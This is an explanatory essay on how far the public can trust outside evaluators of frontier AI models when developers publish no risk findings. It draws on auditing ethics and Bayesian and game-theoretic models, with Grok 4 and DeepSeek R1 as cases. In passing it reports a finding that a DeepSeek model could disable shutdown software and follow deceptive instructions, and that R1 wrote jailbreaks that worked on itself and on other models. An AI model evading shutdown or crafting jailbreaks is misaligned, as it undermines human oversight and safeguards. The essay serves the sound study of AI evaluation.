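# The independence of outside evaluators when an AI developer publishes no risk findings

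## Who judges a model when its developer publishes no risk findings

Outside evaluation is the testing of an AI model by anyone other than the company that built it, including governments, universities, charities and other businesses. For most of the best-known models, this work adds to what the developer has already published about the model's dangers. But some developers release powerful models without publishing any risk findings, so the public has to rely on outsiders. Those with the money and skill to test a leading model are often the developer's competitors, companies that sell protection against AI misuse, or governments whose countries compete with the developer's. Their credibility depends partly on their independence, meaning their freedom from interests and pressures that could change what they test, find or publish.

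### What developers usually publish

Developers call their safety reports system cards or model cards. These reports cover a model's performance, its known limitations and the dangers it might pose, according to *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2025). The practice grew out of voluntary promises, including one that several leading companies made at the White House in July 2023. Sixteen companies made another at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

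xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives a fair idea of the contents. To see how often the model would help with a crime, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put thousands of harmful requests to it in six languages. They asked plainly and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. They also looked for bad habits such as lying and flattery, and they measured what the model knew about biology, chemistry and hacking that would serve an attacker as well as a scientist. The company then described its protections and its training data, and gave an overall verdict: with those protections in place, a low risk.

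The threshold determination matters most here. It is the part of such a report where the developer states whether a model has reached a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger protections. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes how thresholds should work. Evaluators start from a specific path to harm, such as an attack on a power grid, and ask which abilities in a model would remove an obstacle for the attacker. They write tests for those abilities and decide in advance which results would cross the threshold. A result that crosses it should then trigger particular protections.

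xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold" and reports a score of 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The biology section does not give the score that would meet the threshold, so readers cannot tell from it whether 65.5% supports the company's conclusion.

A developer can also publish a rule that is badly chosen. To address the risk of a system escaping human control, xAI's release criterion was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and passed. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. The objection looks right to the extent that this threshold is hard to connect with any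 particular disaster. But the critic could make it only because xAI had published both the threshold and the score.

### Models without a finding

An undisclosed frontier model is a model near the leading edge of capability that a developer releases without a public finding on whether it crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. The developer may have run no tests, may have run them and kept the results private, or may publish results weeks or months later, when many people are already using the model. On the day of release, an outsider cannot tell which is the case. The difference matters because a developer that tested in private at least had the chance to add protections.

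Published test results can also be useless for judging a particular model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, releases new safety results every quarter. In late 2024 it tried various attacks on sixteen models, including one from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reported that the institute does not publicly attribute scores to companies, so outsiders cannot tell how DeepSeek's model did.

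In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to measure how often Chinese developers publish. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that nine companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for safety results that they could match to a specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives these figures:

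| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 22 of the 31 results must have come out after launch. Another 13 releases fit none of the categories, presumably because the company said something about safety but published no result for that model.

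The companies could have tested the 813 models privately, so the figure is not a count of untested models. It is not a count of undisclosed frontier models either. Most of the 857 models must be small versions, specialised tools or minor updates, because nine companies do not produce that many leading-edge systems in under six years. A count of only each company's flagships would be more relevant to danger, and the result might be better or worse. The 31 may also include weak evidence, because a published safety result could be a single score on a test of refusals, which is much less than a threshold determination.

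SemiAnalysis counted documents and did not have to test any models, so anyone who doubts its figures can check them against the same releases. Its motives therefore matter less than they would for a laboratory result that nobody else could reproduce. Still, the firm has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells research on chips and on the rivalry between the United States and China. In *No Red Flags*, an issue of the firm's paid newsletter, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) announced that an "Intelligence War" had begun and promised readers the firm's own data on restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. A finding that Chinese laboratories disclose little probably sells well to the same readers.

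Poor safety practice also occurs outside China. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewers gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral).

### Grok 4 in the summer of 2025

xAI supplies the best-documented American case. Musk presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 in an hour-long demonstration, during which, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), he called it "better than Ph.D. level." It came with no model card, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted on his blog. On 17 July Nolan reported that there was still none, and that xAI had not answered questions about whether one existed. The company had signed the Seoul commitments, which include disclosing what a model can do and being open about risk assessments.

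Researchers disagreed about what the missing card meant. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless." As quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he also wrote that Google and OpenAI, despite their own delays, at least did some safety assessment before deployment and documented it, while xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, disputed this, saying that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Neither man was independent, since Marks worked for a competitor and Hendrycks advised xAI. Marks was right that xAI had documented nothing in public, but readers had only Hendrycks's word that it had tested anything.

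xAI's card carries the date 20 August 2025, six weeks after the launch. AI Lab Watch described it as the company's first. Grok 4 is therefore a case of late results, and people who cite it as a model that xAI never reported on are out of date. Even so, the card does not settle the argument about July. xAI wrote that its figures covered the versions "now available" to customers and listed the protections in place at the time of writing. It gave no dates for the tests. Nobody can work out from the card how well the model that went on sale on 9 July would have resisted a determined user.

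### Capability and safeguards

During those six weeks the public lacked information about both capabilities and safeguards, which reports on AI safety often fail to distinguish. A capability is something a model can do, such as give real help towards a biological weapon. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from using a capability for harm, such as training it to refuse.

With safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests. The rate rounded to zero for plain requests and did not exceed 1% with jailbreaks. With safeguards off, it scored between 60% and 71% on the text questions of the virology test, depending on the version, while human experts score 22.1%. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, scoring 44% to 47% against their 38.4%. xAI fairly added that such scores measure knowledge that could enable weapons development and do not by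 themselves show a higher risk. The company's case for low risk therefore depended on the refusals and filters working.

A small, old model might answer every question about nerve agents but get the chemistry wrong. Its refusal rate, the share of harmful test questions it declines to answer, would be zero, but its answers would be of little use to someone trying to poison people. A tester who published only refusal rates would rank it as far more dangerous than Grok 4.

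A model's safeguards can also be mistaken for a lack of capability. For the Grok 4.5 card, xAI ran a test in which models try to build working attacks on known software flaws. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 73.7%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because, according to a footnote, it refused every task. xAI had switched off its own model's safeguards but could not do the same for a competitor's. The chart is honest if one reads the footnote, but it lists a result of Anthropic's safeguards among capability scores.

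The value of a refusal rate also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it without permission and retrain it until it stops refusing. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator worried about misuse of such a model needs to be able to do the same. For these models, a finding about capability is therefore more important than a refusal rate.

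### Who fills the gap

Testing for dangerous capabilities takes money and scarce expertise, and for some weapons risks it also takes classified information. Few organizations have these, so most of the judgments that reach the public about frontier models whose developers publish no risk findings come from three groups.

Rival developers can test the model using the staff, computers and tests they already have for their own models. Anthropic, for example, has made public claims about the safety of DeepSeek's models. Commercial testers attack AI systems for a fee or sell software to protect them, so a report on a famous model also advertises their business. Governments test models through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, which has published evaluations of Chinese models.

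Some evaluators belong to none of these groups. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026 and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. The group also found that the model could disable software meant to shut it down and would follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. This mixed verdict is useful because it comes from the developer's own country, so national rivalry is not a reason to doubt it.

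### Five threats to independence

Each of the three groups stands to gain or lose from the result, which is a conflict of interest even if the group doesn't let it distort the result. Accountants have thought about such conflicts for much longer than AI evaluators have, because companies pay the auditors who check their books. The profession's international code of ethics lists five threats to an auditor's independence. Self-interest is a financial or other stake in the outcome. Self-review is when auditors have to judge work that they or their firm did earlier. Advocacy is when they promote a client's position so far that their objectivity suffers. Familiarity is sympathy that comes from a long or close relationship. Intimidation is actual or perceived pressure that deters an auditor from acting objectively.

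The code was written with audits in mind, so parts of it fit AI testing only loosely. Advocacy, for example, has to be read to include an evaluator promoting its own cause.

| Threat | Rival developers | Commercial testers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | They sell a competing model | They sell tests and protection, and may want the developer as a client | They gain if their own country's industry wins customers |
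| Self-review | They use tests designed around their own models | They retest safeguards that they advised on or sold | Their findings bear on trade and purchasing rules they have already made |
| Advocacy | They lobby for rules that would bind competitors | They argue that every company needs their kind of product | They promote their own country's AI abroad |
| Familiarity | Slight | Strong with a regular client, slight with a model they test uninvited | Slight with foreign developers, stronger with domestic ones |
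| Intimidation | Slight | A developer can withdraw contracts or access, or threaten to sue | Political superiors control budgets and jobs |

In auditing, most of these threats make the auditor too lenient, because the client pays. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly warn that testing organisations which depend on steady demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. But when the developer of a frontier model publishes no risk findings, it has usually commissioned no evaluation. Rivals and companies that sell filters for the model gain if it looks dangerous. The auditing profession's list of threats is still a good guide to where pressure comes from, but readers who look only for leniency will miss a good deal of exaggeration.

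Governments are a difficult case because their evaluators can have conflicts of interest of their own. Thurnherr and colleagues count independence among the advantages of having government institutes develop tests. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that outside evaluators often have legitimacy through their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", a claim that also supports the case for having the institute. Both mean independence from AI companies. An American official who tests a Chinese model may have no ties to any company but still work for a government that is competing with China. A different conflict can arise when a government tests models from its own country. The UK institute describes itself as a constructive partner that gives developers feedback on their safeguards, so when it retests those safeguards, it is partly assessing its own advice.

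The accountants' code also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind if nothing compromises the judgment behind the conclusion, and independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed third party would not conclude that this judgment was compromised. Anthropic's researchers could test a DeepSeek model honestly and would still lack independence in appearance, because Anthropic sells competing models. A university group with no visible stake could appear independent even if it had decided on its conclusion before testing. Readers of a published evaluation can judge only appearance, so they have reason to ask an evaluator with a conflict of interest for its test questions and raw results, but the conflict is not evidence that the results are wrong.

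## What theory says about learning from an interested evaluator

Readers can still learn something from an evaluator that stands to gain from its verdict. How much they can learn depends on how often the evaluator would have given the same verdict if the truth had been different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate this. Economists have also studied evaluators who anticipate how readers will react and choose what to report accordingly.

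### How far a verdict should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Among 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. A disinterested evaluator flags 90% of the dangerous ones (180) and 10% of the safe ones (80). Of the 260 flagged models, 180 are dangerous, so a flag raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 69%.

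Now suppose a rival developer tests the same models and sets a lower bar for calling one dangerous. It flags 98% of the dangerous models (196) but also half of the safe ones (400). Only 196 of its 596 warnings are correct, so a "dangerous" verdict raises the probability that a model is dangerous to about 33%.

| Evaluator | Flags dangerous models | Flags safe models | Probability of danger after "dangerous" | Probability of danger after "not dangerous" |
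|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Rival | 98% | 50% | 33% | 1.0% |

The general rule is shorter in odds (a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4):

odds after the verdict = odds before it × (chance of this verdict if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of it if the model is safe)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. It is 9 for the disinterested evaluator's warning and 1.96 for the rival's. If an evaluator flagged every model, its warnings would have a ratio of 1, so readers could ignore them.

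These rates are hypothetical. Nobody knows them for a real evaluator, because measuring them would take a large set of models whose danger was already known. Readers therefore have to guess, and a wrong guess can cause a large error. A reader who mistakes the rival for a disinterested evaluator arrives at 69% when the evidence supports 33%. A reader who can't tell which kind of evaluator wrote the report, and thinks the two equally likely, should average their rates, which gives about 44%.

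### Findings that hurt the evaluator

In the last column of the table, the less trustworthy evaluator gives the more convincing all-clear. The rival clears 400 safe models and only 4 dangerous ones, so a model that it clears has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. The disinterested evaluator clears 720 safe models and 20 dangerous ones, so the chance is 2.7%. The rival's all-clear is stronger evidence because the rival was looking for reasons to condemn the model and failed to find them. The same reasoning supports the old rule that a statement against interest, meaning a finding that hurts the party publishing it, deserves extra weight.

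The rule works in the other direction too. Suppose an evaluator friendly to the developer flags only half of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones. Its all-clear is weak evidence of safety, but its warning raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 86%. The Chinese safety group's criticisms of DeepSeek's latest model carry some extra weight for the same reason.

But bias alone does not make an all-clear credible. The rival's all-clear is strong because the rival misses only 2% of dangerous models. A careless rival might flag half of the safe models and still miss 10% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because its tests were too easy or it had poor access to the models. Its all-clear would leave a 4.8% chance of danger, compared with 2.7% for the disinterested evaluator's. Readers also have to be right about which result the evaluator stood to gain from. Anthropic's finding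 that DeepSeek's R1 posed no materially new risk counts as a statement against interest only if Anthropic stood to gain more from the opposite result.

### Claims that nobody can check

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator has fixed habits and that the reader knows them. Economists usually let both sides choose how to act. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this research into two classes. In one, the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. The other began with work in which the informed party can lie freely. The paper itself studies the middle ground, where lying is possible but carries a penalty.

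In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study a sender who knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

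For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Readers want to respond to the true level, while the evaluator wants a response 10 points too strong. If readers believed exact reports, an evaluator that found 40 would report 50. Readers would learn to subtract 10, the evaluator would then add 20, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Readers can still rely on a vaguer report that uses only "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above. They respond to "low" as if the level were 15 and to "high" as if it were 65. An evaluator that finds exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

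With a gap of 5 points between what the two sides want, the evaluator can sustain three categories. At 25 points or more, readers learn nothing. Under further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most categories. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

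In the example, "high" covers 70 points and "low" covers only 30. An evaluator with a reason to exaggerate therefore gives vague warnings and fairly precise reassurance, which agrees with the Bayesian table.

Dan Hendrycks's unsupported statement that xAI had tested Grok 4 was a claim of this kind. A competitor's unsupported remark that a developer's model is dangerous is another. Readers should treat either as a rough signal at most, and ignore it if they think the speaker's interests are far from their own.

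### Evidence that an evaluator can withhold but not fake

An interested party's reports are more informative when they can be verified. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may show or hide any of them but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the law forbids it or the buyer can demand a demonstration. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman earns more when he sells more. Milgrom proves that in every reasonable equilibrium the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer's decision.

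Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and the public assumes that any silent developer is average, at 5.5. Those with 6 or more publish their scores. The silent ones now average 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 publish as well. This continues until only the worst has any reason to stay silent, and by then the public can infer its score from its silence. Milgrom calls it "extreme skepticism" when a buyer assumes that anything the salesman hides is bad for the product.

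Developers of AI models do not behave like this. Most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis reviewed came with no safety disclosure, so at least one of Milgrom's assumptions must fail. A likely candidate is the assumption, which Milgrom himself points out, that the buyer can detect concealment, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders usually cannot do that for an AI developer. Some customers may also not care, in which case the developer loses nothing by staying silent.

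Silence becomes harder still to read when parties with opposite interests study the same question. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, analyse lobbies that research an issue in private and disclose only what helps them. In their setting a lobby either learns the truth about a question or learns nothing. Applied to a model with a 20% prior, the developer would publish only proof of safety and the rival only proof of danger. If *d* is the chance that the developer has learned the truth and *r* the chance that the rival has, then

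P(dangerous | nobody publishes) = 0.2(1 − *r*) ÷ [0.2(1 − *r*) + 0.8(1 − *d*)]

Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of knowing and the rival has not looked. Silence raises the probability of danger from 20% to 38%, because a developer with good news would probably have shared it. If only the rival has looked, with the same 60% chance of knowing, silence lowers the probability to 9%. If both have looked and both are silent, the two effects cancel and the probability stays at 20%.

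Lefebvre and Martimort conclude that a lobby alone on a topic works hard at research, because the decision-maker will hold its silence against it. When lobbies compete on the same topic, silence is ambiguous, so they are under less pressure to do research. By the same argument, a developer might feel less need to publish its own tests once several outsiders have started testing its models. This is a conjecture, since Lefebvre and Martimort study lobbying and take their examples from climate and biodiversity policy.

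### Why anyone would want advocates

Courts rely on lawyers who argue for one side, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for this. Finding evidence takes effort that nobody else can observe, and often an employer can reward only the final decision. A single neutral investigator is then hard to motivate.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a model, promote it or leave things as they are. An investigator has a 40% chance of finding evidence of danger if he looks for it, and the same chance of finding evidence that the model deserves promotion. If he finds both, they cancel out and the government leaves things as they are. If the government pays him only when the decision moves, he is paid 40% of the time for doing one search and 48% of the time for doing both, because exactly one of the two must succeed. Doubling the work adds only 8 percentage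 points, so he will probably stop after the first search. If that search finds evidence of danger, he would rather not learn of any evidence for promotion.

With two advocates, each earns a reward only when his own side wins. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time (when he finds something and his opponent does not), and one who doesn't search never wins. The second search now raises the searcher's chance of a reward by 24 percentage points. These figures are also invented, but the result explains why partisans may find more than a neutral party would.

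Rival developers are advocates of this sort, and nobody has to hire them because they already have a motive to look for danger in a competitor's model. A charity or government has less need of them if it can pay directly for thorough testing whatever the verdict, because Dewatripont and Tirole's argument depends on rewards being tied to the decision.

### When competition brings out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They find that a decision-maker who knows the subject and understands what each party wants may not need competition, because scepticism towards a single party can be enough. For a decision-maker who lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. It can be enough if the parties' interests are so opposed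 that any false belief the decision-maker holds harms one of them, because that party will correct it.

Suppose a rival publishes twelve conversations in which a model helped with a nerve agent, and a naive reader is alarmed. The developer then publishes the other 488 conversations from the same test, and the model refused in all of them. The reader did not need to suspect that those conversations existed, because the developer had a motive to publish them. This works only if outsiders can check the claims, the parties want opposite conclusions, and each holds the evidence that would correct the other. Tests of undisclosed frontier models often fall short on all three conditions.

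Evaluations of biological weapons risk are the hardest for outsiders to check. Evaluators keep many of the test questions secret, because a list of the obstacles to making a weapon, with answers, would help someone trying to make one. Outsiders see only a score, so they cannot judge whether the questions were hard, whether the marking was fair or whether a textbook already contained the answers. Because the public cannot verify the evidence behind the score, its position is much closer to Crawford and Sobel's situation than to Milgrom's. The problem is smaller for ordinary hacking exercises or refusal tests, where an evaluator can publish more of the material, and smaller still for open-weight models.

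Opposed interests are also less common than one would expect from the number of evaluators. Rivals, sellers of filters and competing governments may all want the model to look dangerous, and their natural opponent is the developer. A second evaluator with the same interest as the first adds evidence but no opposition. If two rivals like the one in the first example both say "dangerous", and their errors are independent, the probability rises to 49%, still well below what one disinterested evaluator achieves. If they share the same flawed test, the second report may add nothing.

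Yet the developer may not reply. xAI, for example, did not respond when a reporter asked about Grok 4's missing model card. A developer may stay silent because it has run no tests, does not want to draw attention to the accusation, or has found the same thing. Sometimes the side publishing the comparison lacks the evidence. Opus 4.8 refused every task in xAI's test, so only Anthropic could have supplied a meaningful hacking score for it.

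Later work further weakens the general case for competition. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) let the parties choose what information to communicate and find that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general. It depends on which signals each party can send, so unequal access to a model is a serious problem in itself. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which a reader can be worse off with more informants. One reason, which Lefebvre and Martimort cite from earlier research, is that when information is expensive to gather, adding experts can reduce each expert's incentive to gather it.

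### Publishing only the bad results

Evaluators choose what to publish, and selective publication can make a disinterested test as misleading as a biased one. If the rival described earlier, which flags 98% of dangerous models and half of safe ones, tests 500 of the 1,000 models, picked at random, and publishes only its warnings, it will issue 298, of which 98 are correct. Each warning still means a 33% chance of danger to a reader who knows the rival's error rates, but the public loses the all-clears. A model about which the rival has published nothing may be one of the 202 it cleared or one of the 500 it never tested, so it has a 14.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% if the rival had published an all-clear. Anyone who judges the industry by the rival's published reports will see 298 models reported as dangerous and none as safe.

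Selecting results within a single evaluation does more harm, because it makes warnings less reliable too. The disinterested evaluator's test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If an evaluator runs several tests of that quality on the same model, with independent errors, and publishes only the most alarming result, the chance of flagging a safe model rises above 10%.

| Tests run | Chance that a safe model gets a "dangerous" result | Probability of danger after that result |
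|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |

When the reported result is chosen from ten tests, an accurate test gives weaker evidence than the openly biased rival's single verdict. In practice, tests of the same model tend to err together, so this selection would weaken the evidence less than the table indicates, but readers who do not know how many tests there were cannot correct for it.

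Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has seen. A reader can treat a report on a competitor's model in the same way. If a rival shows the five most harmful answers out of 1,000, the reader can sensibly assume that the other 995 are no more harmful than the mildest of the five, and may all be refusals. To do this, the reader must know that there were 1,000 answers. An evaluator can supply that number by publishing every result, or it can name its tests before running them, as CAISI did with its benchmarks.

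## Tests by rival developers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 without publishing a finding on whether it was dangerous. Anthropic, which sells the competing Claude models, tested R1 itself. Its chief executive described the results in an interview that February, and its head of policy gave Congress some figures in September. The figures support a milder conclusion than the one given in the interview.

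### Amodei's remark

In an interview with *ChinaTalk*, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described national security tests of DeepSeek's model (Schneider, 2025). The tests check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. He also said that DeepSeek's engineers seemed talented and should take the dangers of AI seriously.

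In the same answer, Amodei said he did not think "today's models are literally dangerous in this way," although they might be later that year or the next. This is compatible with his remark about "no blocks," which described safeguards rather than capability. But his account of the tests does not separate the two. A model could do badly on them because it knows more than other models or because it refuses less, and a listener cannot tell from the interview whether DeepSeek's answers were correct.

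Amodei gave no data. He did not name the DeepSeek model or describe the method, and neither company answered TechCrunch's requests for comment, according to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*. (The percentages that people sometimes attach to his remark come from a separate test by Cisco, the networking company.)

Outsiders could partly check Amodei's claim because R1 is an open-weight model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an academic study from April 2025, found that R1 gave harmful responses to "a substantial portion of unsafe prompts." It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, and that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta. These results support Amodei's claim that R1 had weak safeguards, but not that it had "absolutely no blocks," since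 a substantial portion is less than all. They also don't establish whether R1 was the worst model Anthropic had ever tested.

### What Anthropic told Congress

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified before a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in 2025 and then answered its members' written questions. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of R1-0528, an updated version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May. Anthropic gave the model 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons, all of which specialists had rated "concerning." R1-0528 refused 4, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

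Claude therefore answered about half of the questions. Representative Haley Stevens, whose question Clark was answering, had said that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests." Clark gave the numbers but did not point out that they contradicted her. She may have had different prompts in mind, since she was describing requests that were "clearly malicious in intent," and an expert-level question can look like ordinary science. Claude might refuse nearly all openly malicious requests and still answer half of the subtler ones, in which case the 24 questions do not test the claim she was repeating.

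The figures also cannot be the evidence behind Amodei's remark, because R1-0528 did not exist in February. Clark wrote only that the original R1 "rarely refused" dangerous questions compared with American models, which is a weaker claim than "absolutely no blocks," and gave no count for that version.

Clark wrote that DeepSeek's R1 models could not do anything that would create "materially new national security risks." R1-0528 was about six months behind the American frontier in most of the areas Anthropic assessed. Its hacking skills had improved, but it was no better than the original R1 on biology. This is consistent with Amodei's view that the models were not yet dangerous. It is harder to reconcile with Clark's warning, in another answer, that models like R1-0528 "could enhance threat actor workflows" by helping with things that a better-protected model would refuse. Perhaps he meant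 that the help would be minor, or that it would matter more in a later model.

Missing safeguards are more worrying in later models than in current ones. The researcher who led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI wrote in Lawfare that testers had cleared earlier leading models because they were too weak to cause extreme harm, and that nobody could count on such weakness any longer. A company that releases a weak model without safeguards does little damage, but it may do a great deal if it continues this practice as its models improve.

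### What 24 questions can establish

With so few questions, some of the gap between the models could be due to chance. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each refusal rate, which is roughly the range of underlying rates consistent with the result.

| Model | Refused | Answered | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 7% to 36% |
| Claude 4 model with 13 refusals | 13 | 11 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
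| Claude 4 model with 12 refusals | 12 | 12 | 50% | 31% to 69% |

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to judge a difference between two small groups. R1-0528 and the more cautious Claude model gave 48 responses between them, of which 17 were refusals, 13 from Claude and 4 from R1-0528. If the two models were equally inclined to refuse, 17 refusals would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.0145). For the other Claude model, which refused 12 times, the figure is about 3% (p = 0.0305). Both are below the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

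Fisher's test treats the responses as two unrelated groups, but the models presumably answered the same 24 questions. A paired test, which counts only the questions that one model refused and the other answered, would fit better. Running it requires knowing which questions each model refused, and Anthropic has not published that. The totals still limit the possible results. If Claude refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, and nine more, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models never refused the same question, the evidence is much weaker.

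| R1-0528 compared with | Fisher's exact test | Paired test, R1-0528's refusals all shared | Paired test, no refusals shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 model with 13 refusals | p = 0.015 | p = 0.004 | p = 0.049 |
| Claude 4 model with 12 refusals | p = 0.030 | p = 0.008 | p = 0.077 |

Total disagreement is unlikely, because every model probably refused the most blatant questions. R1-0528 almost certainly refused questions like these less often than Claude did, but the size of the difference is much less certain, as the wide intervals in the first table show. The result is also sensitive to single answers. If R1-0528 had refused one more question, the p-value from Fisher's test against the Claude model with 12 refusals would have risen from 0.030 to 0.069.

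The size of the gap matters as much as its statistical significance. R1-0528 answered 20 questions and the Claude models answered 11 and 12, so DeepSeek's model answered less than twice as many as either. Someone who had heard only the phrases "absolutely no blocks" and "consistently refuse" would have expected a far bigger difference.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic has a good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret, but that reason does not apply to most of the other missing information. A table of 24 numbered rows, recording only whether each model refused, would let anyone run the paired test and would reveal nothing dangerous.

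Clark also did not explain what counted as a refusal. A model can decline outright, give a vague answer, or offer general safety advice instead of what the user asked for. The grading rule matters because one answer can move the comparison across the 5% line. He did not report whether the answers were accurate or useful, either.

It is also unclear which settings Anthropic used. DeepSeek's website and app add a filter that the downloadable version of R1 lacks, so the result could depend on which version Anthropic tested. Anthropic likewise had to choose whether to test Claude with the extra filters its customers encounter. Each model may have had one attempt at each question or several. Clark did not disclose how many questions there were before Anthropic narrowed them to the 24 "concerning" ones, or how the models did on the rest.

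Finally, he gave no refusal figures for any other company's model. Amodei's ranking depends on such figures, because calling a model the worst means comparing it with others. One of Clark's claims about general ability shows how much the choice of comparison matters. He wrote that R1 lagged American models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for R1 of 90.8% and 71.5%. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 was behind OpenAI's o1 (91.8% and 75.7%) but ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (88.3% and 65.0%), which was made by Clark's own company, Anthropic.

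### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek for customers. Amodei told Schneider that DeepSeek was "a new competitor" and might now belong with the few big companies able to train leading models. In the interview he also argued for stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China and recommended banning the H20, which Nvidia was then allowed to sell there.

Clark's written answers made similar requests. He objected to the government's decision to license the H20 and urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from "the infrastructure it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers." He also promoted Anthropic's products. All 18 American intelligence agencies were using Claude Gov, a version of its models for national security work, and he proposed giving every government worker an AI assistant and letting agencies buy them faster. A finding that a Chinese competitor's model lacks safeguards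 helps the case for both the restrictions and the products.

Anthropic's first defence is its expertise, since few organizations can write expert-level questions about biological weapons and Anthropic already had to do so for its own models. It also disclosed things it could have left out. Clark also asked the government to take over the job. He wrote that Anthropic's expertise in national security was "limited relative to the federal government" and asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and strengthen its ability to test all frontier models, including Anthropic's. The company had let CAISI test its models under an agreement signed in August 2024. A company that wanted to keep exaggerating a competitor's dangers would be unlikely to invite a better-informed body to check its findings.

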